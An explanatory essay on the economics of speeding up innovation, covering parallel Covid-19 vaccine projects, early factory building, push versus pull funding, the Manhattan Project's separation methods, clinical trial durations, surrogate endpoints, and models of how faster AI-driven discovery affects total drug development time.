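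The company figures from 1944 partly fit Neushul's argument. In January, Merck made 3.1 billion units of penicillin and Pfizer just under 4 billion. By July, Pfizer's monthly output had risen 25-fold from its January level, while Merck's had barely changed. The blog post that reproduces the figures concludes that Merck held back because it expected its own chemists to succeed in synthesizing penicillin. That is possible, since Merck was a leader in synthesis. But Pfizer was also working on synthesis and still built its big plant. Pfizer's twenty years of making citric acid in deep tanks is a simpler explanation for its faster growth.

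## What parallel projects and early factories cost and save

In 1943 nobody could tell whether fermentation or synthesis would supply the penicillin, so backing both was insurance. Such insurance can cost more than it is worth, so anyone who credits money for the speed of a crash program should be able to show how much time the money saved. Economists have worked this out in some detail for the Covid-19 vaccines, and readers can check most of the arithmetic by hand.

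### Why a weaker vaccine can improve the odds

*Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 leading vaccines in development in August 2020, with an estimated chance of success for each. The best four each had a 28.8% chance of succeeding, and so a 71.2% chance of failing. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of all four failing would be 0.712⁴, or about 26%, so a government that backed all four would have about a 74% chance of at least one success.

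But three of the four used the same platform, inactivated (killed) virus, so all three would fail if that platform did not work against Covid-19. D'Souza and colleagues point out that this shared risk lowers the chance of at least one success to 63%.

The model behind these figures assumes that a vaccine can fail at any of four levels. Drawing on experts and published estimates, the economists put the chance that no vaccine would work against Covid-19 at 10%. They gave most platforms a 20% chance of failing, and each subtype within a platform another 20%. A vaccine already in phase 3 then had a 50% chance of failing for reasons specific to it. Its overall chance of success was therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28.8%. The economists raised the platform risk to 40% for mRNA, which had never produced a licensed vaccine, and this lowered the chance of success for an mRNA vaccine in phase 3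 to 21.6%.

Even so, replacing one of the three killed-virus vaccines with an mRNA vaccine raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 66%. The other two killed-virus vaccines and the viral vector vaccine together have a 58% chance. A third killed-virus vaccine adds about 5 points, because it helps only if the platform works and the first two failed for reasons specific to them. An mRNA vaccine adds nearly 8 points, because it can succeed even if the killed-virus platform doesn't work.

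| Vaccines backed, all in phase 3 | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Four at 28.8% each, if failures were unrelated | 74.3% |
| Three killed-virus, one viral vector | 63.1% |
| Two killed-virus, one viral vector, one mRNA | 65.8% |
| Two mRNA, two viral vector, two protein | About 74% |

The last row applies the same assumptions to a mix like Operation Warp Speed's, treating the two vaccines in each pair as the same subtype. Some of the program's six vaccines were still in earlier phases that August, so by these estimates the program had at least a one-in-four chance of producing no successful vaccine.

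Four of the six vaccines won American authorization and a fifth won it in Europe. That is a success rate of 83%, while the model's estimates for individual vaccines were no higher than 29%. Athey and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have been too low, or that officials had inside information about which vaccines would work. Luck could also explain the result, since vaccines against the same virus tend to succeed or fail together. If the true odds were much better than the model's, a government could have had the same protection against failure with fewer vaccines.

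### One at a time or all at once

Suppose that four vaccines each have an independent 28.8% chance of success, cost $1 billion and take a year to develop. A government has a 74% chance of getting a vaccine whether it develops all four together or tries them in turn and stops at the first success. Developing them together costs $4 billion and takes a year. Trying them in turn costs $2.6 billion on average, but when one succeeds, it arrives after 2.1 years on average.

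Working in parallel therefore costs $1.4 billion more and brings a successful vaccine about 13 months sooner. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $26 billion a day, so the extra spending equals the losses from less than 80 minutes of the pandemic. For a disease with smaller losses, parallel work may not be worth the extra money. Allowing for the chance that all four fail, it pays in this example only if having the vaccine a year earlier is worth more than about $1.8 billion.

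Military planners faced this choice long before the pandemic. Nelson (1959) wrote about it in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* for RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. He concluded that parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. The early stage also had to give planners a good deal of information about which design to choose. He mainly advised running several projects while they were cheap, then picking one.

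Nelson later gave a numerical example, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) reworks. A prototype fighter plane costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes are good, the Air Force finishes only one. The last column below adds Nelson's assumed cost of $1 million for each month of waiting.

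| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes at once is both faster and cheaper than building only one, because an extra test costing $10 million often keeps the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Scherer objects that Nelson never considered building the prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. That plan is the cheapest in the table but also the slowest. Building two at once costs $7.6 million more and saves about 15 months, so it is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than about $510,000.

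A failure often teaches something useful about the next attempt, but both examples assume it doesn't. A team that starts everything at once gives up that advantage. If Merck's failed HIV vaccine had been one of ten that companies tested at the same time, the other nine teams could not have used its results to improve their own designs. D'Souza and colleagues think it may still be better to proceed in sequence on cancer, where discoveries tend to build on one another.

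A planner can combine the two approaches by starting a few projects and adding more only if those fail. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance that at least one works within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17, stopping as soon as one succeeds. Parallel teams can also learn from each other, as the wartime penicillin companies did, and vaccine trials that share one comparison group need fewer volunteers.

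### Building the factory before the results

At-risk manufacturing saves time because construction overlaps with testing. If a factory takes three months to equip and the trial takes at least as long, starting both together makes the first large supply available three months earlier. If the vaccine fails, most of the manufacturing money is lost.

In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimated that the factories built early for vaccines that succeeded would let the United States finish vaccinating in July 2021 instead of October, and they valued this three-month gain at $390 billion. That is more than 20 times the $18 billion usually given as Operation Warp Speed's budget. They put the gain for the whole world at $1.6 trillion.

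The estimate is cautious about the harm avoided. At $26 billion a day, three months of the pandemic would cost the United States about $2.3 trillion, six times the estimate. The economists used a lower measure of the harm and allowed for much of the benefit coming from the first people vaccinated, who are usually the most vulnerable. But the estimate may still be too high, because it treats factories as the bottleneck. States were slow to administer the first doses, and producing doses earlier saves lives only if people also receive them earlier.

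Whether to build early comes down to a fairly simple comparison. A factory for a successful vaccine would have been necessary anyway, so building it early wastes money only if the vaccine fails. Early building pays if

chance of success × value of the time gained > chance of failure × cost of the factory.

In Athey and colleagues' example, enough capacity to supply the United States within three months costs about $10 billion. If the time saved is worth $390 billion, a government should build for a vaccine with even a 2.5% chance of success, assuming no other vaccine would be ready. A drug company makes the same comparison with its own money. A company that needs a $500 million factory and would earn an extra $100 million by selling three months sooner should build early only if it is at least 83% sure of success, and few drugs entering phase 3 have odds close to that.

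Higher vaccine prices alone would not solve this. A company with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes 12 times as much capacity. Deadlines are also hard to enforce. The European Union sued AstraZeneca after the company delivered only a third of the 300 million doses due by the agreed date. The EU asked for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at €10 per dose in total. Athey and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for factory capacity directly instead of ordering doses and hoping the company builds enough capacity to make them quickly.

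### Paying for attempts or for success

D'Souza and colleagues show that pull funding can cost the government three times as much as push funding, even though the government pays for pull projects only when they succeed.

In their example, two companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine and build a factory. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%. The stronger company will take part for a prize of $2 billion, since a 50% chance of winning it is worth $1 billion, but the weaker one needs a prize of $10 billion. If the government must offer everyone the same prize, it has to offer $10 billion to attract both. It will then pay for 0.6 successes on average, or $6 billion. Push funding would cover both companies' costs for $2 billion.

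The gap in dollars grows with more companies. Here is the same calculation with five:

| Company's chance of success | Smallest prize it would accept | Expected payment if the prize is $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.0 billion | $5 billion |
| 40% | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 30% | $3.3 billion | $3 billion |
| 20% | $5.0 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10.0 billion | $1 billion |
| Total | | $15 billion |

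Push funding for all five costs $5 billion. If the government knew each company's odds and could offer each the smallest prize it would accept, pull funding would also cost $5 billion on average. The government pays the other $10 billion because it has to offer strong and weak companies the same prize.

Under pure push funding, a company spends someone else's money, so it has less reason to stop a hopeless project or keep its costs down, and people with no realistic chance may apply. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend that the government cover most, but not all, of the cost and offer a prize for success. Athey and colleagues suggest a push share of 85%. In the five-company example, that share costs $4.25 billion. Each company then risks only $150 million, so the weakest needs a prize of $1.5 billion. The government expects to pay 1.5 such prizes, or $2.25 billion, which brings the total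 to $6.5 billion. This is $1.5 billion more than under pure push funding, but it gives companies a reason to care about the result.

The example assumes that companies need only break even and that auditors can measure their costs. Both assumptions are more plausible for factories than for early research, where nobody knows what the work should cost. The example also leaves out how much risk a company can bear, which mattered for a small company like Moderna. Ahuja and colleagues note that even Pfizer did not build enough factories at its own risk to supply the world in 2021. A prize for success persuaded Pfizer to take part but gave it little reason to build on the scale the pandemic required.

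### Five routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project made even larger bets on unproven methods. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which physicists hoped to make in a "pile", an early nuclear reactor. Physicists had three main ideas for separating uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium. Gaseous diffusion would force uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, a centrifuge would spin the gas, and the electromagnetic method would use magnets to sort charged uranium atoms by weight.

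In May 1942 a committee reviewed the methods and could not decide which was best. According to the Nuclear Museum, it recommended pursuing all of them as fast as possible because money was available and the war might depend on the result. Scherer counts five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million. A history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, lists four: the three separation methods and the pile. Scherer's fifth is probably a second kind of pile that used heavy water.

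The committee had good reason not to choose a single method. In December 1941 the favorites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. By the autumn of 1942 the electromagnetic method had moved ahead, and the project's scientific leaders briefly considered relying on it alone, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Gaseous diffusion still lacked a barrier that could resist corrosion.

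That November, officials canceled the centrifuge. They moved gaseous diffusion, the pile and the electromagnetic method to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first, although they later chose an intermediate size for the electromagnetic plant. This went well beyond Nelson's later advice to run projects in parallel while they were cheap. President Roosevelt approved the plan on December 28, when the itemized costs came to $500 million. The government eventually spent more than $2 billion, according to OSTI.

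The project later added another separation method, liquid thermal diffusion, which used differences in temperature. Each separation plant did only part of the enrichment, with the thermal plant enriching the uranium slightly, the gaseous diffusion plant taking it further, and the electromagnetic plant finishing it. According to Scherer, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The piles made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

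The vaccine calculations above are mostly based on the chance that at least one project succeeds, so they would undervalue a set of projects like this one, in which three imperfect separation methods were worth more together than any one alone. A second successful vaccine can also add value when factories are scarce, as when Moderna's doses protected people whom Pfizer could not yet supply.

The canceled centrifuge was one of several good ideas in 1942, but its engineering problems would have taken too long to solve. It later became the preferred method for poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium.

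### How many projects are too many

The first five vaccines on Athey and colleagues' list give a 71% chance of at least one success, the first ten 82%, and all twenty 87%. The twentieth adds only 0.2 percentage points. Adding more vaccines could never raise the total above 90%, because of the 10% chance that no vaccine would work.

D'Souza and colleagues argue that raising the chance of success by even a fraction of a percentage point can justify spending billions of dollars when trillions are at stake. Whether it does depends on what would happen if the program failed. If a full-sized factory costs $10 billion and adds 0.2 percentage points, it is worth building only if success is worth at least $5 trillion. Success could be worth that much if the world would otherwise have no vaccine, but it would be worth far less if another vaccine would arrive three months later.

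Athey and colleagues calculate that 15 full-sized projects for the United States would cost $124 billion more than five and raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points. The extra projects would break even if three months' gain were worth $825 billion. Athey and colleagues judge them worthwhile because they put the gain at $1.6 trillion, but that matches Ahuja and colleagues' figure for the whole world. Ahuja and colleagues' figure for the United States was $557 billion, even with the amount of capacity they recommended. On that figure, a US government that counted only the benefits to Americans should have funded well under 15 projects of that size.

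Ahuja and colleagues nonetheless recommended 27 vaccines for the United States, compared with Warp Speed's six. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the larger program would build mostly small factories, on average about a fifth of the size, and put more capacity behind the likeliest vaccines. Even then, on average almost four-fifths of the capacity would belong to vaccines that failed. The program would still have been worthwhile, with an expected benefit of $302 billion for a cost of $56 billion. Halving the budget would have kept 91% of the net benefit, which suggests that a government doesn't have to get the number exactly right.

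Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, think that in a crisis it is safer to spend too much than too little. They also note that existing economic models offer little guidance on when to build factories at risk, how many to build, or for how many products. The vaccine studies partly answer these questions, but they rely on guesses about how easily industry can expand. Ahuja and colleagues found that the worldwide net benefit of early investment was about twice as large if suppliers could readily add capacity as if they could not. When the supply of bioreactors and trained technicians is limited, some of the extra money just raises their price.

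The most serious limit on parallel projects is that they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a disease is so poorly understood that there is a 90% chance that none of the available approaches will work, instead of the 10% assumed for Covid-19. With the other assumptions unchanged, the twenty vaccines that had an 87% chance of at least one success against Covid-19 would have less than a 10% chance. Adding another hundred vaccines could not raise it above 10%. HIV in the 1990s may have been a problem of this kind, and a government would have done better to pay researchers to find out why the vaccines were failing.

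## Why some clinical trials finish in months and others take years

Backing several vaccines and building factories early saves time before and after a trial, but the trial itself still takes time. In 2020, the large Covid-19 vaccine trials produced results in under four months. A trial of a new osteoporosis drug takes three to five years, even though researchers in that field are unusually good at predicting which drugs will work. Much of the difference comes from how often participants fall ill.

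### Counting cases

A phase 3 vaccine trial typically gives half its volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Researchers can't tell which volunteers have met the virus, so they wait and compare the number of cases in the two groups. The length of the wait follows from a simple rule:

cases = people enrolled × share who fall ill each month × months.

Suppose 15,000 people receive the placebo and the researchers need 150 cases among them. If 0.5% fall ill each month, there are 75 cases a month and the trial takes 2 months. If 0.05% fall ill each month, the same trial takes 20 months.

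The statistician Witold Więcek points out in the magazine Asterisk that doubling the number of participants would halve the wait. But even in 2020, companies needed months to recruit tens of thousands of people, and large trials are expensive. Więcek puts the expected cost of a phase 3 trial of one tuberculosis vaccine at $550 million.

The number of cases researchers need depends on how well the vaccine works. If it is useless, the two groups have about the same number of cases. If it is 95% effective, there is one case in the vaccine group for every 20 in the placebo group, and researchers don't need many cases to see that this isn't chance. For Covid-19, the FDA wanted a vaccine to look at least 50% effective, with enough data to rule out a true figure below 30%. The table shows roughly how many cases, in both groups together, would give a trial a 90% chance of ruling out effectiveness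 below 30%. It assumes 15,000 people in each group and counts the wait from when the vaccine takes effect.

| True effectiveness | Cases needed | Wait if 0.5% of the placebo group fall ill each month | Wait if 0.05% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 60% | 150 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| 80% | 35 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 95% | 15 | 6 days | 2 months |

A better vaccine can shorten a trial about as much as a worse epidemic can. But companies have to choose the size of a trial before they know how well the vaccine works, and in 2020 they planned for a modestly effective one. Więcek says each Covid-19 vaccine trial needed about 100 to 200 infections.

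### The Pfizer and Moderna trials

Both companies injected their first phase 3 volunteers on July 27, 2020.

| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Effectiveness | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Margin of error | 90.3% to 97.6% | 89.3% to 96.8% |

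Pfizer's results fit the rule well. About 0.6% of the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19 each month, and Pfizer counted cases among about 17,500 people in that group for an average of a month and a half, which comes to about 160 cases. If Covid-19 had been a tenth as common, reaching the same count would have taken 15 months.

A surge in infections also helped the trial finish quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech (2023) list November 4 as the cutoff for their first analysis of effectiveness and November 14 for the final one. In those ten days the count rose from 94 cases to 170, both because infections were surging and because more volunteers had passed the point, a week after the second dose, when their cases began to count.

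The vaccine's high effectiveness seems to have saved much less time. If the vaccine had been only 60% effective, Pfizer's trial would still have recorded about 227 cases across its two groups by November 14, well over the 150 it needed to show that the vaccine worked.

An FDA safety rule had more to do with the timing. The agency asked companies to wait to apply for emergency authorization until at least half the volunteers had two months of safety data after their last dose. For each volunteer, the three weeks between doses and the two months of follow-up took about 81 days. Pfizer applied on November 20, 116 days after the trial began, so enrolling the first half of the volunteers and preparing the application took only about five weeks. Better administration could have saved some of those five weeks, but the rest of the 116 days depended on the dosing schedule and how much safety data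 the FDA wanted.

Więcek finds the rule hard to understand because it seems to have applied whatever the size of the trial. The rule is easier to defend than this suggests, because a larger trial can reveal rarer side effects but doesn't make slow ones appear any sooner. Pfizer's trial was also limited in detecting rare side effects. It followed about 19,000 people in each group for a median of two months, which gave it a better than 83% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. Doctors identified the rare blood clots linked to Janssen's vaccine and the heart inflammation linked to the mRNA vaccines only after millions of people had received those vaccines.

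The speed left some questions open. When the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine, nobody knew how well it protected people after the first few months. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* later reported 91.3% effectiveness over six months. Companies also had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars testing other doses or schedules. In early 2021 Britain extended the gap between doses to 12 weeks, without a trial of that schedule, so that more people could get a first dose. Więcek cites a modeling study suggesting that this reduced the country's Covid-19 deaths that year by about 15%.

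CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, estimates that the existing system could have delivered a Covid-19 vaccine in 250 to 300 days at best. The first authorization took 326 days. CEPI is aiming for 100 days in the next pandemic, which would require a different way of testing vaccines.

### Broken bones and failing memory

Osteoporosis weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well in rats by removing their ovaries, and a drug that protects the rats' bones usually protects women's bones too. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials easier to run, reports in Asimov Press that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

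Teslo blames the trials, which typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. They are this large and long because the endpoint is broken bones, which are fairly uncommon even among people at high risk, and because a new drug has to do better than existing treatments.

An example with invented but reasonable numbers shows why this takes so long. Suppose each group has 6,500 people, 1% of those on the existing treatment break a bone each year, and the new drug cuts that rate by a quarter. Researchers would need about 510 fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would have about 114 a year, so the trial would take about four and a half years.

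If the new drug prevented 90% of the fractures, 12 fractures would be enough, and they would occur within about two months. But a bone drug that good is hard to imagine, because fractures also depend on age, other illnesses and how often people fall, and stronger bones don't prevent falls. The drug would also need time to strengthen the bones before it could prevent fractures.

In Alzheimer's trials, researchers usually measure gradual decline instead of counting events. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug that removes a protein called amyloid from the brain, followed 1,795 people with early disease for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of symptoms, people on placebo got worse by 1.66 points and people on the drug by 1.21. Reliably measuring a difference of less than half a point takes a long trial and many patients.

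A drug that stopped the decline completely would open a gap of the same size much sooner, in about five months, because the placebo group lost a little under a tenth of a point a month. Nobody would know by then whether the benefit lasted.

A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take years even if the drug worked perfectly, because researchers would have to wait for people in the placebo group to fall ill. Amyloid begins to build up about 15 to 20 years before symptoms appear, so if a drug worked only before the buildup began, the trial would have to start with healthy people in middle age.

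### The argument over one-year trials

In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei discussed how quickly a "country of geniuses" could cure diseases. Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei answered that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then suggested supposing that they took a year. Teslo's article wrongly attributes that figure to Amodei, though it reasonably reflects his views, since his 2024 essay allowed roughly a year per drug.

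Amodei also told Patel that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could process them, jamming the approval system. He wants lighter rules for drugs with very clear benefits because he thinks the current rules suit "an era of drugs that barely work".

Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. Better drugs would succeed more often, but a drug company's confidence doesn't help a hospital recruit patients faster. Someone still has to enroll 1,000 patients at ten sites, ship the drug at the right temperature and satisfy the regulator. The main example is osteoporosis, where drugs are comparatively likely to succeed but trials are among the longest.

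Better drugs may also be hard to develop with AI, because most AI systems in the field learn from experiments on cells and animals, which are a poor guide to people. Teslo therefore thinks their predictions will not be close to certain without far more data from early human trials, which are slow to run.

Teslo is right that certainty doesn't shorten a trial. A company could be 99% sure that its drug prevents a quarter of fractures and would still need to observe 510 fractures in a trial to prove it. But Amodei's argument depends mainly on how large a drug's effect is, rather than how likely the drug is to work. Osteoporosis drugs reliably have a moderate effect, so they are not a good test of his claim.

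A large effect also helps with the administrative work that Teslo describes. If researchers need a tenth as many events, they can recruit fewer patients, use fewer hospitals and ship less of the drug. Enrollment is a big part of the total. The median trial took 16.3 months to fill in 2025, and if each of a drug's three phases took that long, enrollment would account for about four of the ten years. (Some of that time overlaps with treating the patients who joined first.)

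Imatinib, a pill for a type of leukemia, shows how much a large effect can speed up trials. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA approved it in May 2001, a little under three years after the first patient took it. That is much faster than the usual ten years, but still longer than one year. The FDA also relied on blood and bone marrow tests instead of waiting to see how long patients lived.

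Side effects are the harder problem for a one-year trial. A trial needs more people to detect rarer side effects and more time to detect slower ones, and a very effective drug can still damage the liver in its third year of use. Most patients with a cancer that kills within months would accept that risk. But healthy people would take a pill to slow aging for decades, so a regulator would have good reason to want several years of data before letting millions of them take it.

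One-year trials therefore seem plausible for a very effective drug against a fast-moving disease. They are much less plausible for preventing slow diseases, which is what many of the achievements on Amodei's list involve.

### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, the proposed surrogate for fractures is the change in hip bone density over two years. A trial using it would still last two years but could be far smaller, because researchers can measure bone density in every participant, while only a few participants break a bone.

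Supporters spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as an endpoint for these trials. Teslo, who has studied the case, says the science did not cause the delay. The evidence was in old trials that belonged to different companies, and few people wanted to pay for work that any competitor could then use. The regulatory process was also long and hard to follow. AI could have helped analyze the data, but only after the companies agreed to share it.

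Surrogates can mislead, however. In a trial reported in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35% over four years. It did not significantly reduce fractures of the spine, and the women who took it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere, apparently because the new bone was dense but weak. Anyone who had relied on density alone would have approved a harmful drug. Researchers can find out when a surrogate is reliable only by comparing it with the real outcome in trials of several drugs, so the first few drugs of a new kind may still need long trials.

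Vaccine developers have a similar shortcut for influenza. They already know what level of immune response goes with protection, so they can update the vaccine after testing the response in a small group. Nobody had established such a level for Covid-19 in 2020. Pfizer's trial could not establish one either, because only eight vaccinated people had fallen ill, too few for researchers to compare with those who stayed well.

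Surrogates also affect which drugs companies choose to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers had relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumors, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study attributed the funding gap to shorter trials, which leave a company more years to sell its drug under patent. It estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raised investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produces better drugs for every disease but trials stay as they are, companies will probably develop the ones they can test quickly.

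### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, so they don't have to wait for an epidemic to reach them. Więcek thinks a trial with 100 to 200 people could have shown within weeks that a Covid-19 vaccine worked. Więcek advises 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for these trials and signed up tens of thousands of volunteers, but acknowledges that making a version of the virus safe enough to give people can take months. Więcek also notes that the volunteers are young, and vaccines often work less well in old people, who needed this one most.

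AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, assumes that a challenge trial could have started in July 2020 and finished in two months, while the actual phase 3 trials took four. A separate, larger trial would have checked safety. Saving the full two months looks doubtful, because even people who received their first dose on July 27 would not have been followed for long enough to meet the FDA's safety rule until mid-October. The FDA would also have had to accept a shorter follow-up for testing to finish in September.

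Challenge trials would help more when a disease is rare or has faded, as Zika did, because an ordinary trial might never finish. They are useless for most chronic diseases, such as Alzheimer's, because researchers can't give volunteers the disease and then cure it.

Another option in 2020 was to give the vaccine to people at high risk before the trials ended, under "compassionate use" rules that let patients ask for an unapproved drug. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's Covid-19 response, encouraged this, but no manufacturer did it. Early access could have protected some people in care homes months sooner. The trials would still have been necessary, because nobody could tell how well the vaccine was working without a placebo group.

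### Less paperwork and simpler trials

In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the organizers notify the national regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't repeat the committee's scientific review. In the United States, a company needs an ethics board's approval and must also apply to the FDA. Teslo says Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, although the evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

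This would save time before phase 1, and little or none after it. The FDA's waiting period is only 30 days, so most of the time saved would presumably come from having less to prepare. The bigger benefit may be that researchers could run more small trials and learn from people sooner, which Teslo thinks AI models need. Teslo would keep the FDA's full review for riskier products such as new gene therapies.

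Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much faster a large trial can go when its organizers keep it simple. It tested several possible treatments for Covid-19 at once in ordinary hospitals, comparing them with a shared group of patients who received the usual care. Staff filled in one short online form when a patient joined and another when the patient left the hospital, died, or had been in the trial for 28 days. The first patient joined on March 19, 2020. The researchers announced 89 days later, on June 16, that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for about sixty years, saved lives.

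Of the 4,321 patients who received only usual care, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 22.9% of the 2,104 who also received dexamethasone. The benefit was much larger for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Patients who did not need oxygen got no benefit, and the drug may have harmed them.

Dexamethasone's overall effect was modest, but the RECOVERY trial tested it in only three months because deaths were common and came quickly. Over a month, a patient in the usual-care group was about 40 times as likely to die as a volunteer in Pfizer's placebo group was to catch Covid-19. The trial's simple design also let hospitals enroll thousands of patients while the epidemic was at its height. RECOVERY's speed is some evidence against Amodei's claim that trials are slow mainly because drugs barely work.

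The trial could also skip steps that a new drug requires. Doctors already knew dexamethasone's dose and side effects from decades of use, and factories were making it. A new drug would have needed animal studies and small safety trials before hospitals could give it to 2,000 people.

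## How much faster medicine gets when only the thinking speeds up

So far, AI has helped mostly with inventing new drugs, the step before testing. How much sooner patients benefit depends on how much of the total development time invention takes.

### A ten-year project with instant discovery

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for trials and review. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years, so development would be 1.43 times as fast. Making discovery ten times as fast would achieve most of that gain, because the drug would take 7.3 years, less than four months longer than with instant discovery.

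Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program only so far. The general formula is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

where f is the share of the original time spent on the steps that get faster, and k is how many times faster they get. As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f).

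Crash programs instead save time mainly by starting some steps earlier, while each step generally takes as long as before. Suppose organizers overlap the trials and review in this example so that together they take four years instead of seven.

| Change | Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times as fast | 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
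| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 years | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Overlapping trials and review | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Both of the last two | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |

Overlapping the stages of a project saves three years whether or not discovery is instant. Those three years are 30% of a ten-year project, but 43% of the seven-year project that remains when discovery is instant, so good organization saves a larger share of the total time once discovery is fast.

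AI could also make it cheaper to overlap steps, because companies would waste less money on drugs that fail. The company in the earlier example had to be 83% sure of success before building its factory early. If AI chose drugs so well that 90% of those entering phase 3 reached the market, the company could build early without government help.

The share of development time spent on thinking varies enormously between diseases. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 343 days to reach authorization, and only one of those went to designing it, so instant design would have saved a day. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine design that works for more than forty years without finding one, and an AI that found one might save decades.

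### Jones's model of research

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of steps, but laboratories adapt. When AI makes one task cheap, they can spend the savings on the others. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, included this in a model of how AI affects research. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, bases the answer on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the slow tasks hold back the rest. The starting equation is

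rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^t over all tasks)^(1/t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The outcome that researchers want to improve, such as how long people with heart disease live |
| r | The amount of work done on one task |
| t | How strongly slow tasks hold back the rest (Jones writes θ); always below zero here |
| φ | Whether progress gets easier (above zero) or harder (below zero) as Z improves |
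| ζ | A constant that converts research into progress |

An example with two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, shows what the parameter t does. If one output becomes infinite, the combined output only doubles, to 2, when t is −1. When t is far below zero, the combined output stays at about 1, because the slower task alone determines it.

Jones then works out how a laboratory with a fixed budget should divide its money. The progress that each dollar buys is proportional to

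1 ÷ [g × a^b + (1 − g) × h^b]^(1/b), where b = t/(t − 1).

Here g is the share of tasks that AI does, a is the cost of a unit of work done by AI, and h is the cost of the same work done by a person. (Jones writes these costs as the price of a machine or a worker divided by how productive each is.) When t is negative, b lies between 0 and 1.

The limit on the speed-up follows in three steps. If people do everything, g is zero and progress per dollar is proportional to 1/h. If AI becomes unboundedly good at its tasks, a falls to zero, the first term disappears, and progress per dollar becomes 1 ÷ [(1 − g)^(1/b) × h]. Dividing the second result by the first gives

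largest possible speed-up = (1/(1 − g))^((t − 1)/t).

| Share of tasks AI does (g) | Strictest bottlenecks (t far below zero) | t = −1 | t = −½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

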